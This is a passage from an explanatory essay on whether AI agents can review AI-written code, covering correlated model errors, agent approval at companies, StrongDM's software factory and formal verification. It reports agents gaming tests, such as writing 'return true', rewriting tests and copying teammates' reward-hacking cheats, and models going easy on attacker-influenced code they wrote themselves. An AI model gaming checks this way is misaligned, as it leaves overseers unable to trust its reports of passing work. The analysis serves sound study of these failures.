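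The list of problems is also imperfect, because a model wrote it by comparing each attempt with one solution, and a different design may be just as good. When the researchers tested the method on 100 human-reviewed pull requests, it still recovered 81% of the reviewers' comments. They didn't calculate a false-alarm rate, because a comment that wasn't on the list might still be right. No people reviewed the code that the agents reviewed, so nobody knows whether people would have caught more.

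Running two kinds of review can catch more problems than running one. On code by GPT-5.5, in one of the two reviewing tools, the review with the question list found 129 of the 355 listed problems and the review of the finished change alone found 99. They had 71 in common, so together they found 157, or 44%. A review typically cost 36 to 56 cents for the finished change alone and $1.13 to $2.06 with the question list, so a team could easily afford both. But the team would also get the false alarms from both, and the gain would be smaller if the two reviews missed the same problems. Reviewers did worst on code that GPT-5.6 Sol had written itself, although that code also contained fewer problems.

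This experiment used much newer models than the repository studies did, though OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6. It provides some evidence that reviewing agents still miss a lot, but none about whether they know when they might have missed something. Monperrus's proposal depends on them knowing this.

### Reverts at companies where agents approve changes

Intercom, which makes customer service software, goes further than most of the open-source projects. According to its *AI is approving our pull requests*, agents produce over 93% of the pull requests in its two main codebases, and more than 19% of all pull requests merge without a human reviewer. Separate agents check whether a change matches its description, has correct logic, is safe, and so on. In a test on old pull requests, the system objected to a one-line wording change that looked harmless, because the new text contradicted a rule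 that another part of the program enforced.

The company first tried agent approval on just over 100 pull requests and reverted none of them. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out a fairly high failure rate. If 3% of such changes needed reverting, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates reports no production incidents after an agent approved 500 pull requests at the messaging company Customer.io. By the same reasoning, the incident rate there is probably below 0.6%. Merge time fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes.

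Intercom also reports reverting 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend, the software that runs on servers, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. For the part that users see, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. These figures compare authors rather than reviewers, although the post presents them as support for agent approval. If agents write 93% of the changes and the system approves 19% by itself, people must have approved about four-fifths of the agents' work.

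The figures would be difficult to interpret even if they did compare reviewers, because Intercom's agent refuses to approve large changes. Suppose an agent approves 900 easy changes and 100 hard ones, while people approve 200 easy ones and 800 hard ones:

| | Agent approves | Later reverted | People approve | Later reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy changes | 900 | 9 (1%) | 200 | 1 (0.5%) |
| Hard changes | 100 | 8 (8%) | 800 | 48 (6%) |
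| All changes | 1,000 | 17 (1.7%) | 1,000 | 49 (4.9%) |

The agent does worse than people on both easy and hard changes, yet its overall revert rate is only about a third of theirs. Its policy of refusing large changes is still sensible because it encourages engineers to split their work into pieces that are easier to check and undo. This may make the software safer even if the agent is no better than a person at finding bugs.

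Intercom points out that people had approved every product change that caused an outage in the past, which had to be true if people approved everything. This confirms that human reviewers let serious faults through, but not that an agent would have stopped them. Downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while the number of releases doubled. This figure is more useful because it covers all changes, whoever approved them. But Intercom was changing many other parts of its development process at the time, so agent approval may have had little to do with the drop.

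A fairer comparison would have people and agents review the same changes. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb suggest comparing agents that run on the same or different models by putting known bugs and security flaws into realistic pull requests, then counting how many each agent finds and how many false alarms it raises. Including human reviewers would also show which bugs people catch that agents miss, and how much a company would lose by removing those people from review.

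## Whether the reviewing agent shares the author's mistakes

A second reviewer is useful only if it catches defects that the first one misses. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) raises this as an objection to agent review. When the model reviewing code is from the same family as the model that wrote it, both have learned from much the same material, so they are "two samples from the same prior", meaning that they share the same learned tendencies. The strength of the objection depends on how much their mistakes overlap.

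Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share *m* of the defects. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if one reviewer's misses tell you nothing about the other's, and 1 if both always miss the same defects. The share that gets past both is

*m*² + *r·m*(1 − *m*)

If two reviewers each miss a share *m* of defects, and their misses have correlation *r*, the share that both miss is *m*² + *rm*(1 − *m*). The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second comes from the reviewers having similar weaknesses. With 100 defects and *m* = 0.2, each reviewer alone would miss 20. If *r* is 0, both miss the same 4 defects. If *r* is 0.5, the share is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, so both miss the same 12.

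Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of defects, and the first misses 20. The second catches 16 of those 20 if the reviewers' misses are uncorrelated, but only 8 if the correlation is 0.5. A company that had measured only each reviewer's catch rate could easily expect 16 in both cases.

When an agent reviews another agent's code, every defect in it is one the author failed to notice. The review's value therefore depends on how often the reviewer catches that author's mistakes, which could be much less often than it catches defects in code generally.

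### What more votes can buy

Running the same model again can catch defects it missed by chance, but not those it never notices. A correlation of 0.5 could arise because a model never notices 11 of the 100 defects and misses each of the other 89 one time in ten, at random. One review then lets about 20 defects through, two let about 12 through, and three or more let about 11 through, so reviews beyond the third add expense with almost no benefit.

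Statisticians express this as the number of independent votes a panel is worth. For *k* voters with an average correlation of *r*, that number is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models on a set of about 1,000 items, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. By this formula, a panel of any size with that correlation would be worth less than 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

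The voting rule matters too. If any reviewer can block a change, adding a reviewer can only reduce the number of defects that escape, though it may raise more false alarms. Under majority voting, the others can outvote the only reviewer that saw a defect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the vote sometimes missed it because models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

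Software has an advantage here because a lone reviewer can prove that a bug is real by writing a test that fails. Without such a test, Claude Code's verifiers, which vote on bugs that other agents have reported, could reject a real bug because they all misunderstand it.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced the same problem with human programmers. In the 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming for systems where failure would be dangerous. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The most optimistic estimates of the method's reliability assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

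John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs. Six versions never failed, and the others succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than would be expected if failures were independent. In the worst cases, eight of the 27 versions failed on the same input.

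Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people made mistakes in the same places, though not always the same mistakes. The experiment showed that people can work separately and still fail together, though it didn't show that extra versions were useless. Giving an author and a reviewer separate conversations therefore doesn't guarantee that their mistakes will be independent.

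Human reviewers are also a poor standard of independence. They may have had the same training, misread the same ambiguous sentence, or trust the same colleague. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) cites an analysis by Murphy-Hill and colleagues of more than two million code reviews at Google, in which senior engineers faced about 62% lower odds of strong pushback than junior ones. Senior engineers may write better code, but reviewers in a separate experiment favoured the senior author even when the code was identical. This bias might explain roughly a third of the gap at Google, although that estimate combines two very different kinds of measurement. A second human reviewer won't help much if both reviewers defer to the same senior author.

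### How often models make the same mistake

The broadest measurements of shared errors come from exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. With 349 models and harder questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

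These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not values of *r*. They still matter for review, because a reviewer that reaches the same wrong answer as the author will approve it. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The marking model scored models weaker than itself too highly, especially those from the same company.

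More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. If that is true of code review, better models lower *m* but raise *r*. Suppose *m* falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while *r* rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Both reviewers then miss 5.5 defects in 100, down from 8.8, but the second reviewer catches only 45% of what the first one misses, down from 56%.

Coding agents tend to fail together too. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests, with each request building on the agent's code from the previous one. On the first attempt, all ten agents completed the same 16% of the chains, and none completed another 16%. If the agents had failed independently, we would expect fewer than one chain in either group. As in Knight and Leveson's experiment, much of this overlap probably occurs because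 some tasks are harder for everyone. Whether the overlap comes from hard tasks or similar training, a company that adds a second reviewer still gets less benefit than it expects.

### Whether models go easy on their own code

A model might be able to see a fault and still excuse it in its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions, including code changes, that appeared either as the model's own earlier output in the conversation or as a user's submission in a new one. Models tended to judge the same action as more correct or less risky when it appeared as their own. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve a code change that followed an attacker's hidden instructions when the change appeared as their own.

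The leniency was greatest for bad code. Given one fix that worked and one that didn't, models in a new conversation rated the working fix higher about 99% of the time. The figure fell to 92% when they had written the fix in the previous turn, and to 89% when they wrote and rated it in the same reply. Neither telling a model that it had written the code nor giving it more time to reason made much difference.

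This supports the usual reply to the objection, which is to start the reviewer in a fresh context, as the Claude Code team does. But a fresh context only removes the influence of the earlier conversation. The reviewer still has the same training and still reads whatever the author wrote in the change itself. In one task in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tests reviewing agents, every model approved a faulty condition in Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers. A code comment and the pull request description both gave the condition's intended behavior, and the models assumed the code matched it.

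Models seem to favour their own code less than people often assume when they review it outside the conversation in which they wrote it. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between its own solution to a problem and another model's. When only one had a docstring, a short explanation at the top of the code, Claude picked that one 84% of the time. But it also picked the documented solution 76% of the time when other models had written both. Once the researchers removed such differences in style, they found no significant preference for a model's own code. DeepSeek's model even preferred its competitors' solutions.

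Differences in strictness can also look like favouritism. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three agents scored their own and each other's research papers. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was the harshest reviewer of every agent's papers, and Kimi Code was the most generous. Someone who saw only the marks Kimi Code gave its own papers might have mistaken its general leniency for bias.

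### A reviewer from another company

Monperrus recommends mixing models. But in most of the agent-reviewed pull requests that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb counted, the same product wrote and reviewed the code, though it may have used different models for the two tasks.

The blogger paddo runs a second model on code that Claude has already reviewed, and checked the logs from September 20 to October 27, 2026. Codex, Grok or Gemini had reviewed a change after Claude in 51 cases, and found at least one serious bug in 29 of them. The bugs included a refund that the program counted twice after a payment timed out, and a flaw that let one user read another's files. About a quarter of all the second models' findings were wrong.

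These figures are rough, as paddo admits. The 29 reviews covered only about ten changes, and one large change accounted for 12 of them. Programmers sometimes edited the code between the two reviews, so some of the bugs weren't in the code Claude reviewed. Claude was also running at medium effort, and a small model extracted the counts, which paddo only spot-checked. Claude decided which findings were real, so it may have rejected correct ones that it didn't understand. The logs also don't show what a second review by Claude would have found, so some of the benefit may have come from reviewing the code twice rather than from using a different model.

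*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared adding a second review by the same model with adding one by a different model. The reviewers checked 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had generated, which contained 150 planted errors. One fresh review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. Claude and GPT-5.4 both missed 65 of the errors, compared with about 54 expected by chance. This is a correlation of about 0.3, so their mistakes were far from identical but not independent.

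But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant, so GPT-5.4 may have helped mainly because it was a good reviewer. On code alone, a fresh review by Claude scored slightly higher than one by GPT-5.4 after Song accounted for false alarms. Claude's results also varied a lot between runs, and a program matched comments to planted errors without a person checking the matches.

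Switching to a weaker reviewer can do harm. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two agents write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a final version.

| Author | Passed without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by Codex GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
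| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex repaired three of Claude's failed programs and broke 13 that had worked. Requiring the reviewer to return a program probably made this worse, because the author can ignore a bad suggestion from a reviewer that only comments. Still, being different from Claude was not enough alone to make Codex a useful reviewer of Claude's code.

Cuadron and Gupta's results are a bigger problem for the idea of mixing models. They had ten models from four companies each judge 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong. On average the models were right 53% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The three OpenAI models were stricter, but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. Part of what a team gains by adding Codex to Claude may therefore come from adding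 a stricter reviewer. The authoring agent's own testing had already missed the mistakes in this code, so they were presumably harder to catch than average. Even so, combining several reviewers that can barely tell correct code from wrong code won't produce a good reviewer.

### Cheating that spreads

In the cases so far, the mistakes overlapped because the reviewers were similar or the tasks were hard. Agents that work side by side can also copy each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. An agent could report the faulty test or, against its instructions, cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer.

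When working alone, 7% of the agents cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file showing what its teammates had submitted and whether an automated check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then added a reviewing agent, which approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that next saw the cheat in the file also cheated, although the file marked almost all of the cheats as rejected. Agents may treat an approval as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows them a method that passes the test. A team that measures its reviewer only by how many bad changes it blocks would miss this effect. Rejected pull requests usually stay readable, so other agents could learn from them too, though Vaid hasn't yet tested whether deleting the rejected work would help.

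Warnings worked best when they came early. When an honest agent named the faulty test in the team's chat before the cheat had been accepted, 20% of the agents cheated. When the same warning came after the check had accepted the cheat, 82% did. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating only from 96% to 68%. A reviewer that works alongside the authoring agents should therefore object before the change merges, because a later correction undoes only part of the damage.

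A fresh context also helps here. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and went on to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test all 84 times. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more than an OpenAI model did. The experiments measured whether authors copied cheats, so it remains unknown whether reviewers also become more lenient when they see colleagues approve cheats.

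### When each agent leaves it to another

Agents can also miss the same problem because none of them thinks it is their job to deal with it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one managing and eight writing code. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said the program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

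With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. With two weaker models, the gap was five points or less. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. So good results from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, are a poor guide to how a team will perform.

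Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having the coders review each other, and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither these changes nor a group chat consistently brought the team back to the single agent's level.

Based on the agents' records, this seems to be because agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, and less likely to fix the harm if they found it. These differences in behaviour accounted for about 84% of the gap between the team and the single agent on the sepsis task, but much less of the gap on the news task.

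The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. A company whose agents each review one pull request at a time could similarly assign one agent to test the combined result and allow it to fix any problems. This doesn't eliminate shared blind spots, because the agent in charge has blind spots too. The study also used only Claude models, and its tasks forced a choice between safety and cost, which most code changes don't.

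### Checks that don't depend on a model's opinion

All these remedies rely on one model's judgment of another's work. Reviewers can also look at different evidence. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) tests a system in which two model calls must agree before an agent's proposed action goes ahead, when the data behind the proposal may be out of date or damaged. The table shows how many unsafe proposals both calls approved.

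| | Both use the same data | One uses an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the evidence helped much more than changing the model. That advantage largely disappeared when every source was faulty, so a second source is useful only if it can be right when the first is wrong.

In programming, running the code can provide that independent evidence. A test gives the same result no matter who wrote the program or how persuasive its comments are. But the reviewers in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* spent only 8% of their turns running code, and most of the rest reading and searching.

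Who writes the test also matters. Cuadron and Gupta found that the agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake, presumably because an agent that misunderstands a request tends to write a test with the same misunderstanding. Hidden tests based on the original developers' work did better. Telling an agent that failed these tests only that its work was wrong, and giving it one chance to repair it, raised the share of chains completed from 51% to 59% on average. In a follow-up with two models, naming the failed tests once helped as much as about three rounds of saying only that something was wrong.

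Occasional false alarms did little harm. When Cuadron and Gupta deliberately rejected one correct submission in ten, the share of completed chains fell by at most two percentage points. A wrong test can do much more damage if agents treat its result as final. In Vaid's experiments, every correct program failed the faulty test, and only programs that cheated passed.

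## Who checks the specification and the tests

A test that runs the code can settle a disagreement between two models, but somebody has to decide what the test should expect. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to add free delivery on orders over $50. The agent assumes the $50 threshold applies before coupons, writes the code that way, and adds a test in which a customer with $60 of goods and a $15 coupon gets free delivery. The test passes. If the owner meant $50 after coupons, the shop loses the delivery fee on every such order even though all its automated checks pass.

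When agents write both the code and the tests, a passing test shows that the two agree. This catches slips such as typing $500 for $50, but it isn't evidence of what the owner wanted. Asking another agent to check the tests doesn't solve this, because that agent also has to get its idea of the right answer from somewhere. At some point, the tests have to be checked against something other than an agent's reading of the request, such as the owner's answer or a program that already does the job.

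Agents can sometimes check new code against an existing program. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Paul Dix on a project in which AI wrote a million lines of code and refined them over a couple of months, until the program was reliable enough to run on millions of developers' machines. The agents were translating existing software into another programming language, so they could use the old version as an "oracle", a source of right answers. The result is impressive, and Dix thinks critics make too much of the oracle's role. But the old version already defined what the software should do. A new feature has no old version to check against, and an agent that faithfully copies an oracle will also copy its mistakes.

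### StrongDM's software factory

The best-known attempt to build new software without anyone reading the code comes from StrongDM, whose products control who can use a company's computer systems. In July 2025 its co-founder Justin McCarthy started a team with two engineers, Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. Under the team's rules, people must not write or review code (McCarthy 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). McCarthy had noticed that earlier models accumulated mistakes during long projects until the program collapsed, whereas a version of Claude released in October 2024 tended to build on what it had got right.

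The team did not get far until it added tests, and then the agents took shortcuts. One was to write "return true", which makes a function give the answer yes for every input. A function that controls access to a database would pass a test this way if the test tried only authorized users. Agents could also rewrite a test to match the code when the two were stored together.

The team therefore wrote "scenarios", which describe a user's whole task from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. AI developers keep exam questions out of a model's training data for the same reason. A language model judges how each run went, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of runs, across all scenarios, that would probably satisfy the user. McCarthy prefers a share to a pass or fail because many of the team's products contain AI themselves and may behave differently each time.

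An average satisfaction score can hide a serious fault. Suppose the team runs 50 scenarios 20 times each. If the scenario for removing a dismissed employee's access fails every time and the others always succeed, satisfaction is still 98%. For security software, that one scenario could matter more than the other 49. McCarthy gives no minimum score and doesn't mention any scenario that must always succeed.

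The products also had to work with outside services such as Slack and Okta, which manages employees' logins. Running thousands of scenarios an hour against the real services would have exceeded their usage limits, so agents built working imitations of six of them, which the team calls digital twins. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, explains that the agents worked from each service's public documentation. Taylor added that the aim was for each twin to work with the popular client libraries, the ready-made code programmers use to connect to the real service. This was a good choice because the libraries came from outside the factory, and if the agents had misread the documentation, the twin would probably fail with them. A twin could still differ from the real service in a way that neither the documentation nor the libraries revealed, in which case the product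 would work in every simulation but fail for customers.

McCarthy's benchmark is spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for. Willison puts that at about $20,000 a month and finds the method much less interesting at that price, because only a company with very profitable products could afford it.

Willison had visited the team in October 2025, when it was three months old and already had working demonstrations. He thinks the most consequential question in software development is how anyone can prove that software works when agents write both the code and the tests. He compares StrongDM's hidden scenarios to an expensive but highly effective outside testing team. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) is more critical, because the same kind of technology writes the code and judges whether it works.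 The evidence on shared mistakes supports that objection. But the paper overstates its case by saying that no human wrote the tests, since it also says that people curate the scenarios. The shop's owner, who knows how a coupon should work, can be the final check on the code that handles it, but only if the owner thinks to write a scenario with a coupon in it.

There is little public evidence of how well the factory's software has worked, and McCarthy's account gives no figures for faults or outages. The team released two pieces of software that outsiders can examine. One, a coding agent called Attractor, consists of three specification documents and no code, and users are supposed to have their own agent build it. The other, a store for conversation histories, has about 32,000 lines of code.

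A month after McCarthy published his account, the security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM. Ordman's *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition* (2026) describes the products at length but does not mention the factory. McCarthy now runs a company called Diffusion and still promotes software factories. Lagonsin's *Delinea joins Anthropic project to test identity security* (2026) reports that in September Delinea was using an Anthropic model to examine its own security code. This is a sensible precaution, but it is not evidence about the quality of the code the factory produced. The project therefore shows that three people could get working software this way, but not how often it failed.

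### A two-person factory with published results

*What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (Cate, 2026) describes a team that merged 31 changes in April 2026 and 931 in November. The team builds the software for Twill, a hiring marketplace where members recommend people they know for jobs and get paid if a company hires them (Cate, *Escaping the No-Code Platform by Building a Software Factory*, 2026). The team spends more on running automated checks than on AI.

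One of its rules targets worthless tests. For every change, the agents must break the fix on purpose, show that a named test now fails, and then restore the fix. The system checks this again before the change merges. This catches tests that pass whatever the code does, but it wouldn't catch the mistake about coupons. The test for that change would fail when an agent removed free delivery and pass when the agent put it back, even though the shop's delivery rule is wrong.

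Cate also counts hotfixes, urgent repairs to the version that customers are using. There were eight in August, seven for defects, and four in November, one for a defect and three for urgent business changes. The team investigates each failure and adds a check for that class of bug. The drop is encouraging given how much the output grew, but hotfix counts, like revert counts, leave out less urgent repairs and unnoticed faults.

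Also in August, Twill launched its platform. Cate says the launch exposed the team's blind spots because its checks had been theoretical until real users arrived. One would expect this if the checks reflected the builders' idea of what people would do.

People at Twill still do several checks that don't involve reading code. They accept or reject changes to how each screen looks, review how many database records an update will affect, and sign in after a release to click through the product. An owner must also approve changes to the database.

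### Why repeated correction may not be enough

Twill improves its software by fixing each failure and adding a check so that it can't recur. There is a serious argument that high-stakes work needs more than this, however many times agents repeat the process.

AI safety researchers call a task "crisp" if a program can easily check the result and "fuzzy" if checking it takes judgment. A programming contest is crisp because the organisers have inputs and a way to check the answers. Agents also write code and run tests when they work on real software, but checking that the software meets its specification is usually fuzzy. A specification may require a system to be fast and secure without settling how much speed to give up for security. Other requirements emerge only during the work, perhaps when a programmer finds that some customers have no surname and has to ask what to do. If an agent decides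 without asking, there may be no test for that decision, because nobody else knows there was one to make.

Suppose a program has 100 faults and its tests can reveal 80 of them. An agent that keeps repairing whatever fails can eventually pass every test with 20 faults left. More rounds against the same tests won't find those 20. They can also make the program worse, because a process that keeps whatever scores well will keep changes that pass the tests without solving the problem, as StrongDM found with "return true".

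In most software, users gradually run into the bugs that tests missed, and somebody fixes them. That helps little if the first visible failure is a disaster. Suppose researchers run an experiment to decide whether a new AI model is safe to release, and a bug in the scoring makes a useless safety method look good. The program runs, its tests pass, and the researchers get the answer they hoped for. People look much harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them than when it pleases them, so repeated correction tends to remove the errors that produce disappointing results and leave those that produce welcome ones. This argument implies that people must understand important code well enough to tell whether it does what they intended, at least until someone shows that automated checks can reliably find what the tests miss.

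The argument gives strong reasons not to trust repetition, but weaker reasons to think that a person must understand the code. People who read code also miss a lot, and the reviewers at Microsoft caught mostly shallow faults. In an August note, Willison (2026) says that reading every line has never been the most effective way to validate a change. Instead of reading the code, the researchers could run their experiment on a method they know is useless. If it gets a good score, the scoring is broken. They do need to understand the experiment well enough to think of this check, and someone who has read the code will probably think of more. High-stakes work clearly needs evidence from checks that the agents weren't trying to pass. A person's understanding of the code is one source of such evidence, but the argument doesn't show that it is the only one.

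### Software that people buy without reading

Another reply is that people have always relied on code they haven't read. Almost nobody who buys accounting software inspects how it works. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, gives an example from his time as an engineering manager. If another team gave him a service that resized images, he would read the instructions, try it on some images and start using it. He would look at the code only if something went wrong.

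He now treats agents much the same way for routine work, and it makes him uneasy. Unlike a team of people, Claude Code has no reputation to protect and doesn't have to answer for what it builds. He also worries about what sociologists call the normalisation of deviance, in which people become more comfortable skipping a precaution each time they skip it without harm. After an agent gets a hundred simple jobs right, he could end up trusting it with one it will get wrong.

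People who buy software can depend on it without understanding its code, but they normally rely on the seller's engineers to understand it. In a factory like StrongDM's, nobody has read the code. Buyers also rely on other customers' experience. Willison says a large company wants its customer database software to have worked for at least two other giant companies for six months. He has come to value a program's history of use more than its tests and documentation, because an agent can now produce impressive versions of both in half an hour.

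A history of use is good evidence about failures users notice, such as blurred photographs, but not about hidden ones, such as a service secretly keeping a copy of every photograph. A buyer could ask how the seller tested the software, but an honest answer would not help much because, as Stanford Law School points out, no industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score.

Sometimes reading the code would not help much either. In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes a security-critical program that works out the structure of commands in bash and PowerShell, two languages for controlling a computer. He doesn't read the code, partly because he doesn't know either language well enough to model it himself. He says the project would not exist if he had to. Instead he analyses failures, which takes a day or two of work with agents, and feeds what he learns back into the process. This approach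 is reasonable as long as he finds the failures before an attacker does.

### Proving that code meets a specification

Formal verification can give some software a much stronger check than tests or a record of use. A programmer writes the specification in a precise logical language and supplies a proof that the code meets it, and a program called a verifier checks the proof. The proof covers every possible input, while tests try only particular ones. A sound verifier rejects a false step whichever person or model wrote it, so this check avoids the problem of a reviewer who shares the author's mistakes.

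However, the verifier can check the code only against the specification it has. For example, a function that sorts a list of numbers should return 1, 1, 2 when given 2, 1, 1. An obvious specification is that the output must be in ascending order. The table adds one requirement at a time and shows a wrong output that still meets all the requirements so far.

| Requirement added | Wrong answer that still passes |
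|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | An empty list |
| It is as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every number in it appears in the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| Every number in the input appears in it | 1, 2, 2 |
| Each number appears as many times as in the input | None |

A verifier could accept a program that gave any of these wrong answers without any error in the proof, because the mistake is in the specification. A person would probably notice it after trying one example. Even the full list of requirements leaves some things open. If the shop sorts its orders by date, the owner may care which of two orders from the same day comes first.

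Checking a specification instead of the code saves effort only if the specification is simpler than the code. Ankit Jain, whose company Aviator sells tools to engineering teams that use AI, thinks it usually will be. In *How to Kill the Code Review*, he argues that people should review plans and acceptance criteria written before the code, and need not read the code unless something fails. His criteria are plain-language examples that software turns into tests, not logical statements with proofs. A reader replied that people who favour this approach underestimate how hard a full specification is to write compared with code.

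Sorting supports Jain's position. However complicated the sorting method is, the specification only has to require that the output be in ascending order and contain each value as many times as the input did. Payroll software with hundreds of unrelated rules supports the reader's position, because the specification has to list the rules too and may end up nearly as long as the code.

### How much agents can prove

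Agents are already good at proving properties of small programs. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which an agent repeatedly revises its work until the verifier accepts it. The system verified 725 of the 782 programs (92.7%) in DafnyBench, a standard collection.

Whole codebases are harder, because a change in one file can invalidate proofs in others. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 codebases adapted from real projects, with 2,705 specifications in total. The agents had to write the code and prove that it met every specification. For example, one specification for a banking program required every new account to have a balance of zero. The best agent fully solved 27 of the 43 codebases. Ten were too hard for every agent tested, even when the researchers supplied the code and asked only for proofs.

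People had reviewed all these specifications, but some were still wrong. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to meet or that the researchers' own code was incorrect. This uncovered several errors that the human reviewers had missed, so agents can help check specifications as well as code. But a proof that a specification is impossible to meet can only expose one that is too strict or contradicts itself. It can't expose one that is too weak, such as a sorting specification that doesn't require the output to keep the input's elements, because that specification is very easy to meet.

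Models often write weak specifications. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example for a function that should switch the case of a letter. The verifier accepted a specification that covered only lower-case letters and allowed any capital as the result, so a function that turned "a" into "Q" would have met it. The verifier also accepted an empty specification, which every program meets.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* how misleading a verification rate can be. They had Claude Opus 4.7 solve short programming tasks using a method from Li and colleagues (2025). The model writes each solution in the verification language Dafny, and a tool then translates it into Python. On one set of tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the solutions, but only 5.3% of those contained any statement of what the result had to be, and only 1.9% referred to a requirement defined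 in the separate specification. For most of the rest, the verifier had confirmed more basic points, such as that the program would eventually stop. Claude was following an example in the instructions that also didn't state what the result had to be, so these figures don't measure what Claude can do.

Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects any solution without a link to the separate specification. Of the solutions it accepted, 11.5% on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from errors in a translation tool or a hidden test rather than a bad specification. But a specification can easily be too weak even when the proof refers to it. In their example, the specification for finding the largest number in a list requires only that the answer be at least zero, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3 and 7 passes.

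It also matters whether the specification is written before or after the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested specifications that models wrote for programs, some of which were faulty. Only about a quarter of the faulty programs got a valid specification that matched the original requirements. Verification failed with most of the other specifications, so the faulty code did not pass. When faulty code did pass, it was usually because the code had misled the model, not because the specification was weak. An agent that bases a specification on the code can turn a bug into a requirement. This supports Jain's advice to write the criteria first, and it would be safer still to have them written by an agent that never sees the code.

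Developers have released stronger models since most of these experiments, and agents will probably complete more proofs. But better proofs won't fix a specification that leaves out what people wanted. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes this as a general limitation of verification, which can show that code meets a specification but does little to help people judge whether the specification captures what they intended.

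### What moves to the specification

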